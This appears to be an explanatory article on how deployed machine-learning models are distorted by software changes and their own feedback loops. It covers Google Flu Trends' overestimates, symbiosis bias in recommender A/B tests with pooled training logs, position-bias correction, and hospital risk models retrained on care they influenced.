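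Over the same period, Google made roughly 500 improvements to its search engine in a typical year, according to Google's *The evolution of search in six minutes* (2011). These changes made the search logs what Sculley and colleagues call an unstable data dependency. By 2012 the model's input came from a search engine noticeably different from the one that had produced its training data. This training-serving skew had built up over several years.

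### How large the errors were

In the 2012–13 season, Flu Trends estimated the flu peak at 10.6% of doctor visits, while the CDC put it at 6.1%. David Lazer, a political scientist, and three co-authors reported in the journal Science in March 2014 that the problem had started earlier, with estimates too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011.

"The Parable of Google Flu Trends" also compared Flu Trends with a simple forecast based on earlier CDC reports and the time of year. The mean absolute error was 0.486 percentage points for Flu Trends and 0.311 for the simple forecast. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information that the CDC's delayed reports lacked.

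Correlation, the usual measure of success, helped to hide the problem. It shows whether two curves rise and fall together, but a curve that is always twice as high as the true one can still correlate with it perfectly. In 2012–13 the squared correlation between Flu Trends and the CDC's figures was 0.90, even though Olson and colleagues found that Flu Trends had overstated the season's extra illness by a factor of 2.7.

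Measuring errors in percentage points also made the errors in the first bad winter look small. In the first week of 2012, Flu Trends estimated 2.86% and the CDC reported 1.74%. The gap was only 1.1 points, but the estimate was about 65% too high.

### The case against the search engine

The Science article argued that changes to Google Search were a likely cause of the errors. In June 2011 Google announced that it would suggest additional searches, which could lead someone looking up the flu to search for treatments. In February 2012 it began to list possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms, which could prompt more searches about how to tell flu from a cold.

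Lazer's group looked for signs of this with Google Correlate, a public tool that finds searches whose popularity follows a given curve. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold closely tracked Flu Trends' errors. This correlation doesn't establish what caused the errors. Google had kept the model's search terms secret, so the group couldn't check whether the model used those searches.

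Google's announcements support the argument less well than the dates suggest. The June 2011 change came just before the long run of high estimates, but the examples in *Organizing lists of related searches* (Provine, 2011) are Greek philosophers, film casts and vegetables, with nothing about illness. *Fresher related search suggestions* (Mukherjee and Westall, 2008) also shows that Google already offered related searches in June 2008, so they were affecting some of the data behind the 2009 model.

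The February 2012 change did concern health. *Improving health searches, because your health matters* (Zeiger, 2012) describes a list of conditions that people could click on after searching for a symptom. But the estimate was already 65% too high six weeks before Google announced the change on 13 February, so the change can't have started the errors, though it may have added to those of the next winter.

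The make-up of the 2009 model is another reason to doubt that extra treatment searches were more than a small part of the cause. In Cook and colleagues' breakdown, cold and flu remedies accounted for only 4% of the model's search volume, and symptoms for 69%. If the estimate rises in proportion to Q, searches for remedies would have had to grow more than thirteenfold to raise it by 50%. This is a rough check, because some searches about treatment may have been in other categories.

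Another change to the search engine could still be responsible. Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) lists 40 changes for February 2012, including a new data source that widened the coverage of related searches. However, when a company makes several changes a week, almost any error will start close to one of them, so timing is weak evidence that a particular change caused the error.

Google could have directly tested whether the changes to its search engine affected what people searched for by keeping a random group of users (a holdout) on the old results page and comparing how often each group made the searches the model used. Neither Lazer's group nor Copeland's reported such a comparison. The changes to the search engine, the fixed model and the errors are documented, but the link between the changes and the errors is an inference.

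### Media alarm and badly chosen searches

Copeland and colleagues at Google attributed the error to heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 season, which they concluded had led worried but healthy people to search for flu. The service's software for removing sudden spikes in searches was designed for news stories whose effect lasts three to seven days, so it didn't catch searches that stayed unusually high for a whole season.

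Flu Trends may have added to alarm about flu. In *Algorithmic futures*, Duclos (2019) describes how news reports of the service's record-breaking estimates encouraged more searches, which raised the estimates further, much as in a hidden feedback loop.

In a follow-up paper, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) replied that Google's chart of news coverage seemed to begin only in 2010, which left out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic. They doubted that coverage in 2012–13 had exceeded coverage of those events, during which the 2009 model did relatively well. The model's performance then is limited evidence, because Google had fitted it to data from the bird flu scare and the first wave of the pandemic, so only the autumn of 2009 tested it on new data. Their stronger objection is that media alarm in 2012–13 can't explain an estimate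 that was already 65% too high a year earlier.

In 2008 The New York Times printed one of the search queries used in the model, and Copeland and colleagues report that traffic on that query increased immediately. This supports both explanations, because seeing a query in a newspaper or on Google's results page can evidently lead people to search for it.

A third explanation is that Google chose the searches badly. Among 50 million candidates, many will match a short record by chance, and choosing them on that basis is called overfitting. The record had 1,152 data points, from nine regions over 128 weeks, but these were less informative than 1,152 independent points because the regions had their flu seasons at roughly the same time and the weeks covered only four winters. Any search that was popular in winter could fit. For example, searches about high school basketball were in the top 100,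 though not in the 45 that Google used.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, 2015), which had Google co-authors and used the original search data. The researchers rebuilt the Flu Trends method and examined 21 weeks in the winter of 2011–12 when its estimates were much too high. On average, the search "rsv", which refers to a different respiratory virus, contributed 24.5% of the estimate, while "flu symptoms" contributed only 17.5%.

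The study also tested Elastic Net, a form of regression that gives each search its own weight and sets most weights to zero. Over the 2011–12 season, its average error was 9.8% of the CDC figure, compared with 33.1% for the rebuilt Flu Trends. Both methods used the same search logs and were trained only on earlier seasons. A better choice of terms and weights would therefore have avoided most of the error, however Google's engineers or the news had affected searches that year. But the rebuilt model differed from the live one, and the study doesn't explain why searches such as "rsv" became misleading.

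Poor selection is therefore the best-supported explanation for the 2011–12 errors, and media alarm probably added to the errors of the following winter. Changes to the search engine are also a plausible contributor, but nobody has measured their effect.

### Google's repairs and the end of the service

In 2013 Copeland and colleagues announced two fixes, reducing the influence of searches during heavy news coverage and switching to Elastic Net. They tried several models on the worst week, in January 2013, when the CDC figure was 4.52% and Flu Trends had estimated 10.56%. Refitting the old model to data from 2003 to 2012 gave 8.21%, and Elastic Net gave 5.82%. The more recent fit removed about two-fifths of the original error, and Elastic Net removed about another two-fifths. It is unclear how much of this reached the public service, since Stefansen says the model for 2013–14 still used the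 original method.

The new version did better, but its estimates were still too high in 23 of the 31 weeks that Lazer and colleagues checked, and its peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Its mean absolute error was 0.211 points. Adding the CDC's earlier reports and Flu Trends' own recent errors reduced the error to 0.085. With only 30 weeks of national data, that improvement could have been due to chance, but across ten regions it was statistically significant. The new estimates were about 12% lower than the old ones for the same weeks, so Google may have lowered all its estimates without making the model better at distinguishing flu from other reasons to search.

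In October 2014 Google launched a model that used CDC data during the flu season. Lazer called the overhaul "great" but still wanted to see at least some of the search terms, according to The New York Times' *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data* (2014). On 20 August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would stop running its own website and give the data to research groups and the CDC. Google told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

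### Recalibration against doctors' reports

Google could have corrected much of the error without knowing its cause. The CDC's figures arrived about two weeks late, but they then showed exactly how wrong the earlier estimate had been. The combined model in Lazer and colleagues' follow-up makes use of this. Write G(t) for Flu Trends' estimate in week t and C(t) for the CDC's figure:

estimate(t) = α + β₁G(t) + β₂C(t−2) + β₃[G(t−2) − C(t−2)] + β₄[G(t−3) − C(t−3)] + a term for the week of the year

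The two bracketed terms are the latest known errors. In the simplest version, β₁ is 1, β₃ is −1 and the other coefficients are zero, so the model subtracts the error of two weeks ago from today's estimate. If Flu Trends estimated 6% two weeks ago and the CDC has now reported 4% for that week, the error was two points, and today's estimate of 7.5% is corrected to 5.5%. The calculation is the same whether the error came from a new link, a frightening headline or a badly chosen search term.

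How much this correction helps depends on how the error develops. If a software change suddenly adds two points and the effect lasts, the estimate is wrong for two weeks and then right again. If the error instead grows by 0.2 points a week, the uncorrected estimate is off by 4 points after 20 weeks, but the corrected one is never off by more than 0.4. If the error spikes for only one week, the correction arrives after the spike has gone and creates an error in the opposite direction. Flu Trends' errors mostly lasted, and one week's error helped to predict the next.

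A more thorough method is to refit the whole model every week. Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn*, did this with 100 search terms, each with its own weight, using only CDC figures that would have been available at the time. For 2012–13 their typical error was 0.9 points, compared with 2.2 for Flu Trends. Their model still overestimated the peak, at 7.7% compared with the CDC's 6.1%. Two weeks later, when the CDC's figures showed the error, the refit reduced the weight on searches about flu incubation and increased the weight on "flu symptoms". The test was retrospective, and it changed the method as well as how often the model was updated, so the improvement can't be attributed to weekly refitting alone.

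Refitting works here because the labels come from outside the product. They are patient counts reported by clinics, which a change to Google's results page does not directly affect. In the illustration of Facebook's late clicks, by contrast, the software that missed the clicks also produced the labels for the next model, so retraining repeated the error.

The CDC's figures have their own faults. Cook and colleagues note that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic, which raised the count. The first figures for each week are also incomplete, and the CDC revises them as more clinics report. A model that is refitted every week has to use these early figures, then be refitted when the corrected ones arrive.

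## Recommendation systems: A/B tests whose two arms train on each other's data

Companies that run recommendation systems constantly run A/B tests, a kind of comparison that could have tested the effect of Google's search changes. In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each user to a control arm, which keeps the current version of the product, or a treatment arm, which gets the new one. If the arms are large, a difference in clicks between them should come from the change, and the company uses that difference to predict what would happen if everybody got the new version.

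The prediction assumes that neither arm affects the other, which is false when the arms share training data. When a video site tests a new ranker (the model that orders the recommendations), both rankers usually retrain during the test on one pool of logs of responses from both arms. Each ranker therefore learns from responses to videos that the other recommended. Holtz, Brennan and Pouget-Abadie (2023), in *A Study of "Symbiosis Bias" in A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, named the resulting error symbiosis bias. Si (2023) describes the same problem in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*.

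*A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) reports that pooling is widespread in industry. Pooling is the simplest arrangement to build, since every model reads the same database, and it gives each model more data. Companies also run tests mainly to improve a product, so exact measurement may matter less to them. Jeunen adds that the arms can affect each other even if neither ranker retrains, because both may use inputs, such as numerical summaries of users' tastes, that other software keeps updating from everyone's behaviour.

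### A test with the wrong sign

Suppose the current ranker gets 1,000 clicks per 10,000 visits. A new ranker sometimes shows videos that few people have seen, to test whether people like them. It loses 1% of clicks, or 10, through this exploration. But some of the videos are good, and every model that trains on the logs can then recommend them, which adds 3%, or 30 clicks.

| Clicks per 10,000 visits | Current ranker | New ranker |
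|---|---|---|
| Each running alone | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| In a test with pooled logs | 1,030 | 1,020 |

The test shows the new ranker getting about 1% fewer clicks than the old one, although launching it would raise clicks by 2%. If the company rejects it, the discoveries gradually go out of date and clicks fall back to 1,000. The same error can make a harmful change look good. If the site already uses exploration and the company tests turning it off, the test shows a 1% gain, but launching the change lowers clicks by 2%.

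The example assumes that both models retrain during the test, that the discoveries help them equally, and that the current ranker would not have found the videos itself. It also assumes that exploring on part of the traffic is enough to find all the good videos, but the result would have the wrong sign even without this assumption. If half the exploration brought half the benefit, the current ranker would get 1,015 clicks and the new one 1,005, still 10 fewer.

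The loss from real exploration can be much smaller than 1%. *Online Matching* (2023) reports a loss of only 0.05% in overall engagement when a system explored a large pool of recent videos. With a loss that small, a pooled test would show almost no difference between the arms and would not detect any of the benefit.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, worked out when sharing data reverses the sign of the measured difference between two algorithms. In their model, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best one. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best results so far. When it learns only from its own data, it can settle on a mediocre option after a few unlucky results, so its expected regret grows in proportion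 to the number of rounds, T. An algorithm that explores at the right rate keeps its regret to the order of log T.

When the two algorithms share data, the greedy one learns from the other's exploration without having to explore itself, and its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs. It then appears to win by order log T, even though it would lose by order T if each algorithm ran alone. The estimated difference has the correct sign if the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, since the unnecessary exploration still adds to its regret during the test.

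Jeunen's simulation shows that pooling data can reorder a whole ranking of methods. Five algorithms chose among 11 items, with click rates evenly spaced from 5% to 15%, for two million rounds. With pooled data, the greedy methods did very well and ε-greedy, which occasionally picks an item at random, did worst. With separate data, ε-greedy came second to Thompson sampling, which chooses each item with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. Real catalogues have far more items, so the simulation shows that the effect can occur but not how large it usually is.

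Pooled logs can also make a model worse. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a test in which one arm's model uses an input that the other's lacks. Suppose a new ranker uses subscription status and shows documentaries mainly to subscribers, who click on most things. The old ranker, which lacks that input, learns only that documentaries get many clicks, and starts recommending them to people who don't want them. In the simulation, the damage to the model without the input lasted as long as the test did, and made the other arm look better by comparison.

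### Evidence from a live recommender

The best field evidence comes from an expanded version of Holtz and colleagues' paper, *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. It examines a test on a large industrial recommender. The test boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. If the model learned from the treated countries which new items were good, it would also recommend those items more in control countries with similar tastes.

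The data fit this explanation. Among control countries, viewing of recent content rose more where users engaged with much the same content as users in treated countries. In the treated countries, the amount of overlap made almost no difference. The boost and the change in viewing are documented, and the model was learning in production, but the link through the training data is inferred from a correlation. The researchers say their before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous causal evidence. People in similar countries might also have shared the same new videos with each other.

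Li and colleagues suggest a check that companies could make without changing how they train their models. Most tests start small and give the new version more traffic in steps. If giving more traffic to the apparent winner lowers the average result across both arms, the winner may depend on the other arm's exploration. In the example above, where the current ranker appears to win, suppose discoveries grow in proportion to the traffic that explores. Raising the current ranker's share from 50% to 90% then lowers the overall average from 1,010 clicks to 1,002, and the check detects the problem. But if 10% of traffic is enough to find all the good videos, the average rises from 1,025 to 1,029 and the check does not detect it.

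### Separate training data and reweighting

The most direct remedy is to train each arm's model only on that arm's logs. Every test then requires training and storing two models, each with less data. In the example, if discoveries grow in proportion to traffic, a new ranker with half the users gains 1.5% from them and loses 1% to exploring. The test shows +0.5%, which has the right sign but is only a quarter of the true effect. With a tenth of the users, the ranker gains 0.3% and the test shows −0.7%, which again has the wrong sign.

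Si proposed a way to use more of the data. An extra model estimates, for each logged example, the probability that it came from the treatment arm, judging by the features of the user and the item. Training then weights the examples by

weight for the treatment model = P(treatment | features) / p

weight for the control model = (1 − P(treatment | features)) / (1 − p)

where p is the treatment arm's share of users. In an even split, if 80% of the examples of some kind come from the treatment arm, each counts 1.6 times for the treatment model and 0.4 times for the control model. If the two arms produce identical data, every weight is 1 and both models use everything. Si proved that, if the probabilities are accurate, the weighted data have the same distribution as each arm's own.

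He tested this on a simulated video site with long and short videos, where the arms differed in how much weight the ranker gave to the chance that a viewer would finish a video. He ran 100 simulated tests, each with 1.28 million users. The table gives the results for one measure, the share of short videos that the site recommended. The false alarms come from tests in which both arms were identical, so a sound method should produce them about 5% of the time.

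| Training during the test | Average error, 50% in treatment | Average error, 20% in treatment | Spread between tests, 50% in treatment | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled logs | +1.8 points | +1.7 points | 0.2 points | 4% |
| No retraining | +1.1 | +1.3 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate logs | −0.3 | −1.9 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted logs | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Separate logs nearly removed the average error in an even split, but results varied so much between tests that a single test was of little use. The false alarms arise because the usual statistical formula treats users as independent, but everyone in an arm gets recommendations from the same model, so a model that happens to train badly affects them all. The formula gave an uncertainty of 0.1 points when the real spread was 1.5. Weighting had the smallest average error but still gave far too many false alarms on this measure. On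 viewing time and finishing rates, its false alarm rates were 9% and 11%.

Dable, a South Korean advertising company whose software bids for ad space in automated auctions, tested a related idea on live traffic. In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) kept a log entry from the other arm only if their own model would have ranked the same ad highly and bid a similar amount. For comparison, they first ran the new model on all traffic for two days, so that it learned only from its own data. They then split traffic between the old and new models for two days to produce mixed logs, trained four versions on those logs in different ways, and ran all five models side by side for three days.

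The cost per click was 19.58 in local currency for the reference model, 9.73 for the version with pooled logs, and 10.74 for the one with separate logs. The version with a filter on the bids alone came closest to the reference, at 20.02. But the 95% confidence intervals for the reference (13.33 to 32.16) and the pooled version (5.95 to 20.08) overlap. The test covered one advertiser, and the reference was trained on data from earlier days than the others, which could account for some of the gap. The test shows that filtering is practical on live traffic, but it is weak evidence that filtering corrects the bias.

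### Clusters of users and isolated catalogues

Another remedy is to assign each cluster of people with similar tastes, such as a country, to a single arm. The models still share their logs, but each model then learns about a user's tastes mostly from that user's own arm. If a share q of the useful information still crosses between clusters, the test in the example shows 2 − 3q percent. This is +1% when q is one third, and the sign is correct as long as q is below two thirds.

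Randomizing clusters instead of individual users reduces statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. People in a cluster resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information than an independent one would. Analysts usually estimate the effective sample size by dividing the number of users by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation between its members. With clusters of 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.01, the divisor is about 11, so a test on eleven million users is about as precise as one that randomizes a million users individually.

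A company can also give each arm its own users and its own part of the catalogue. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes tests in which, for example, 5% of users explore 5% of the items. This keeps the number of users per item the same as in a full launch and prevents discoveries in one arm from reaching the other.

Isolation also makes the product worse during the test, because each user has fewer items to choose from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Price of Isolation* by isolating groups of users at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, without changing anything else. Reducing the share of creators available to a group from 70% to 10% cut viewing time on unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In a smaller group, with 2% of users and 2% of creators, the loss was 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but exploration tests usually measure the unfamiliar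 content.

A larger platform doesn't necessarily avoid this loss. Shen and colleagues model a user's enjoyment as the quality of the best match among n items. If match quality follows an exponential distribution, in which outstanding matches are rare, keeping only a share p of the items reduces enjoyment by a fraction of roughly ln(1/p)/(ln n + 0.58). For p = 10%, the loss is 16% with a million items and 11% with a billion. If outstanding matches are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), the loss approaches 1 − p^(1/α), where α is the tail index, and this limit doesn't depend on n.

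The best remedy is unclear. In the 2023 simulation by Holtz and colleagues, clustering removed the bias completely, but the clusters were based on users' true tastes, which a real company doesn't know. In the expanded version's main comparison, with 100 users and 1,000 items, clustering helped least and isolating both users and items helped most.

### Testing a button changes the training data

The change under test doesn't have to involve a model. Suppose a site ranks videos and articles by their predicted chance of a click, and both start at 5%. The design team tests a larger play button, which raises clicks on videos to 6% in the treatment arm. With half of the users in each arm, the pooled logs show 5.5% for videos and 5% for articles. After its next update, a model with no input for the button's size will rank videos above articles for everyone, including control users who have never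 seen the new button. The control arm no longer shows how the old design would have performed.

If the team drops the button, the clicks from the test stay in the archive, as the data from Feature A's three bad days did. Recording the button's size with each impression and giving it to the model as an input would help. Si's weights also need adjusting, because their basic form assumes that the arm affects clicks only through what the site recommends. For changes that affect clicks directly, Si gives a version in which the weight also depends on whether the user clicked.

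At the games platform Roblox, a redesign of the thumbnails in the recommendation feed had no significant effect in A/B tests, but analyses after each of its two launches found an improvement. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, suggest two reasons. Creators may have made new images to suit the format, and the recommender may have learned from the extra clicks on content that looked good in the new format. They give no figures and don't separate the two explanations, and the improvements after launch could also reflect unrelated changes, so the role of retraining is a conjecture.

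A campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms provides better evidence. For a week in 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of short clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It boosted the clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and stopped for each user once one had appeared. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) found that late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

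Luo and colleagues argue that the clips revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated, and that it then showed those users more celebrity content. About 18% of the treatment group received a clip, against 2% of the control group, so an average rise of 2.18% across the whole group would mean a rise of about 13% among the people whose feeds the boost changed. A rise that large from one clip of under 30 seconds is easier to explain if the rest of the feed changed too. Because users were randomly assigned, the campaign's effect on use is well established, but the recommender's relearning is inferred from changes in people's feeds and behaviour.

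### Correcting for position

An item's position on the page has a similar effect, known as position bias. People click more on items near the top, regardless of quality. A model that trains on raw clicks will overrate whatever it already ranked first, and then rank it first again.

The standard correction splits the chance of a click into two parts:

P(click on item i in position j) = e(j) × r(i)

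Here e(j) is the chance that a user looks at position j, and r(i) is the chance that a user who looks at item i clicks on it. If people look at the first position 80% of the time and the third 40% of the time, an item with r = 10% gets clicks on 8% of its impressions in first place and 4% in third. Dividing these rates by e(j) gives 10% in both cases. In training, each click is therefore weighted by 1/e(j). Another method gives the model the position as an input during training, then sets it to the same value for every item when ranking.

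To estimate e(j), engineers can randomly swap items between positions for a small share of traffic and compare the clicks. The estimate holds only for the page design they measured it on. Suppose the design team tests taller thumbnails that push the third item partly off the screen, so that only 20% of users in the treatment arm look at it. The item's click rate in that arm falls to 2%, and the pooled logs show 3%. The correction still divides by 40% and gets 7.5% instead of the true 10%, so the model underrates items from third place in both arms. After a full launch, the correction would give 5%. To avoid this, the team would have to log the design with each impression and estimate e(j) separately for each design.

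Even an up-to-date correction makes estimates less precise. If only 2% of users look at the tenth position, each click there counts 50 times, and a few accidental taps can noticeably change an item's estimate. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this, which brings back part of the bias. The formula also assumes that attention depends only on position, but a striking thumbnail can draw attention to an item far down the page.

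## Hospitals: new record systems, and models retrained on care they influenced

Hospitals use models to predict which patients are likely to die, develop sepsis or lose kidney function. These models get their inputs and labels from the electronic health record, the software that stores each patient's measurements, treatments and outcomes. A software change can affect a model by changing how the record describes patients. It can also change patients' care, and therefore the outcomes that the next version of the model learns from.

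### A heart rate under a new code

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive-care record system, Philips CareVue, with MetaVision. The new system stored every measurement under a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

The hospital's records make up MIMIC, an anonymised dataset on which researchers have trained many clinical models. The public version hides the year of treatment to protect patients, so researchers usually trained and tested their models on a random mix of years. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the real years, so they could test what would have happened to a model in use during the switch.

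The researchers used records from 21,877 intensive-care stays to train and test models that predicted from the first 24 hours whether a patient would die in the unit. The inputs were 181 laboratory results and vital signs, plus basic facts such as gender. To imitate a hospital that retrains once a year, they tested each model on one year's data after training it on all the years before. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

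| Model | Average AUROC, original codes | Average AUROC, grouped codes | Largest drop, original codes | Largest drop, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network that handles missing data) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

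The drops compare the first test year, 2003, with the worst later year. With the original codes, accuracy fell rapidly in 2008. The old codes were now empty, so a model trained on them received no heart rate for any new patient, as though nobody had measured it. Most of the models did not recover quickly even with retraining, presumably because most of the archive still used the old codes. GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of new data. A test on mixed years would have hidden the problem. The random forest scored 0.82 on such a test, compared with its real average of 0.76.

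To address this, the researchers used expert knowledge to sort the 181 items into 68 categories by clinical meaning, then converted the values to common units and averaged them. Both heart rate codes went into one category, and three kinds of blood glucose test went into another. Automatic methods did less well. Matching the items' descriptions to a medical dictionary helped some models but not others, and a standard method of compressing the data did worse than leaving the codes unchanged. But grouping by hand takes work, and another hospital would have to draw up its own categories.

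The change of record system was real, but Nestor and colleagues trained their models years later, and none of the models guided patient care. The loss of accuracy is therefore an estimate of how much a deployed model would have lost.

### An alert that switches itself off

Grouping the codes doesn't help when a software change affects the patients themselves. Suppose 100 patients a year arrive with a certain pattern of test results, and 40 of them would die under the usual care. A hospital's model has learned this risk, and the hospital turns on an alert for every patient whose predicted risk is above 30%. Doctors respond with earlier treatment, and only 20 of the 100 die. The hospital then retrains the model on that year's records, and the new version predicts a risk of 20%, which is below the threshold. The alerts for these patients stop, doctors go back to the usual care, and deaths return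 to 40 a year.

If the hospital keeps retraining on only the latest year, the next version learns a risk of 40% and the alerts return. Deaths then alternate between 20 and 40, averaging 30. Training on the whole archive gives about the same average, because the estimated risk hovers around the threshold. If the hospital had never retrained the model, deaths would have stayed at 20.

The labels in this example are all correct, unlike those in the illustration of Facebook's late clicks. The 80 patients labeled as survivors did survive. The retrained model's predictions are accurate for patients who get an alert, but wrong about what would happen to those patients without one.

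Let r be the risk without alerts, a the share of alerts that doctors act on, and e the share of deaths that acting prevents. Then

recorded risk = r × (1 − a × e)

With a threshold of 30%, the alert for a patient with a risk of r = 40% disappears once a × e exceeds 25%. For a patient with a risk of 80%, a × e would have to exceed 62.5%. Patients only slightly above the threshold therefore lose their alerts first.

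Retraining can also make a model underestimate patients' chances of survival. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance. The hospital withholds ECMO from such patients, they die, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital will have no records showing that these patients would now benefit.

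### Simulated retraining

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this self-fulfilling loop with 31,269 intensive-care stays from the Boston hospital. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, they changed the record to a death, as if doctors had given up on treatment. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

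The model initially flagged 20% of survivors wrongly. When doctors trusted it completely, that share kept rising with each update. Yet the AUROC of a logistic regression model stayed stable, because AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked by risk, and the feedback loop raised the predicted risks without changing the ranking much. In another test, a random forest retrained every year did worse than one left unchanged since 1997. Without the feedback loop, yearly retraining did much better than no retraining.

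Models retrained only on the past year's records were among the worst affected, and those retrained on all the old records as well were less affected. After a change of record system, the opposite approach can work better. Adam and colleagues note that in the study by Nestor and colleagues, models trained only on the previous year adapted fastest. Grouping the codes eases this conflict because the old records remain usable. Adam and colleagues grouped the codes in their own data and saw no comparable drop in 2008.

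Adam and colleagues call their work a "worst-case analysis". In the simulation, when doctors trusted the model completely, every patient it wrongly flagged died. More sceptical doctors slowed the damage considerably. Of the methods a real hospital could use, leaving every flagged patient out of the retraining data worked best.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated alerts that saved patients' lives, using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions to the Boston hospital and Mount Sinai in New York. They divided the records into successive periods, trained a model on one period and simulated its deployment in the next. They then changed the outcome to survival for a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, and retrained the model.

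After each retraining, the researchers reset the alert threshold so that the model predicting deaths still caught 90% of them. The decline in performance therefore appeared as false alarms instead of missed patients. After one retraining, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged.

In an earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 when only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, so false alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the worked example.

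Some of that loss may have come from simulated neglect rather than successful alerts. The simulation also changed 1% of correctly unflagged survivors to deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model had rated them safe. If 10% of patients die, the successful alerts change 4.5 labels per 1,000 patients and the neglect changes about 4. But Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impaired models even with little or no neglect.

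A second scenario involved two models that shared no code. The first predicted acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. Preventing the injury therefore prevented some deaths, which changed the labels for the second model, which predicted mortality and was trained later. Its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 when 18 of the 1,074 deaths in its training data were prevented. A team building a mortality model might not know that a kidney alert had been in use.

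In a third scenario, both models ran at once and neither was retrained. Acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition, which could make the other model's prediction outdated. This reduced each model's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

### The search for real cases

In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* said that researchers had not yet observed such feedback loops in healthcare. The evidence is still mostly hypothetical. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate both kinds of loop with invented patients, and Ansari, Baur and Admon's June 2026 study, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, relies on simulation. The mechanism is plausible and the simulations agree on its direction, but they can't show how often it harms patients.

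One reason for the lack of cases may be that few medical models retrain themselves. Healthcare Dive reported that when US regulators issued guidance on the subject in December 2024, the AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning they could not change in use.

The loop is also hard to recognise from accuracy figures. Ansari and colleagues took a published model, left it unchanged, and simulated doctors who responded to its predictions with effective treatment. The better the treatment worked, the worse the model's measured accuracy got, because patients it had correctly flagged survived. A hospital that saw this might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives. Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients while its predictions remain accurate.

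### Corrections and their limits

Giving the model the treatment as an extra input may not correct the problem. Doctors treat the sickest patients most, so an ordinary model may learn that treatment goes with a higher risk of death. Ansari and colleagues warn that its predictions for treated patients would then be even further from their actual outcomes. In the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, models relied too heavily on a similar input, which recorded whether staff had acted on a prediction. Excluding patients whose predictions staff had acted on did not fully solve the problem either, and it requires a record of those actions that many hospitals don't keep.

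Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many patients would have died without the alerts. In the simplest case, where treatment has the same average effect before and after the alerts begin, their formula for flagged patients is

risk without alerts = recorded risk − (effect of treatment × rise in share treated) / share flagged

Suppose the 100 patients in the worked example are the only ones flagged among 1,000. Treatment lowers their risk by 20 percentage points, and the share of all patients treated rises by 10 percentage points. The corrected risk is 0.20 − (−0.20 × 0.10)/0.10 = 0.40, which is the original figure.

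The result depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital estimated a 10-point reduction in risk, it would get 30% instead of 40%. Without a trial, it would have to estimate the effect from ordinary records and assume that they include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which nobody can check. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient. The hospital can use it to score the old model fairly, but not to produce labels for retraining, because nobody knows which 20 of the 80 survivors would have died without treatment.

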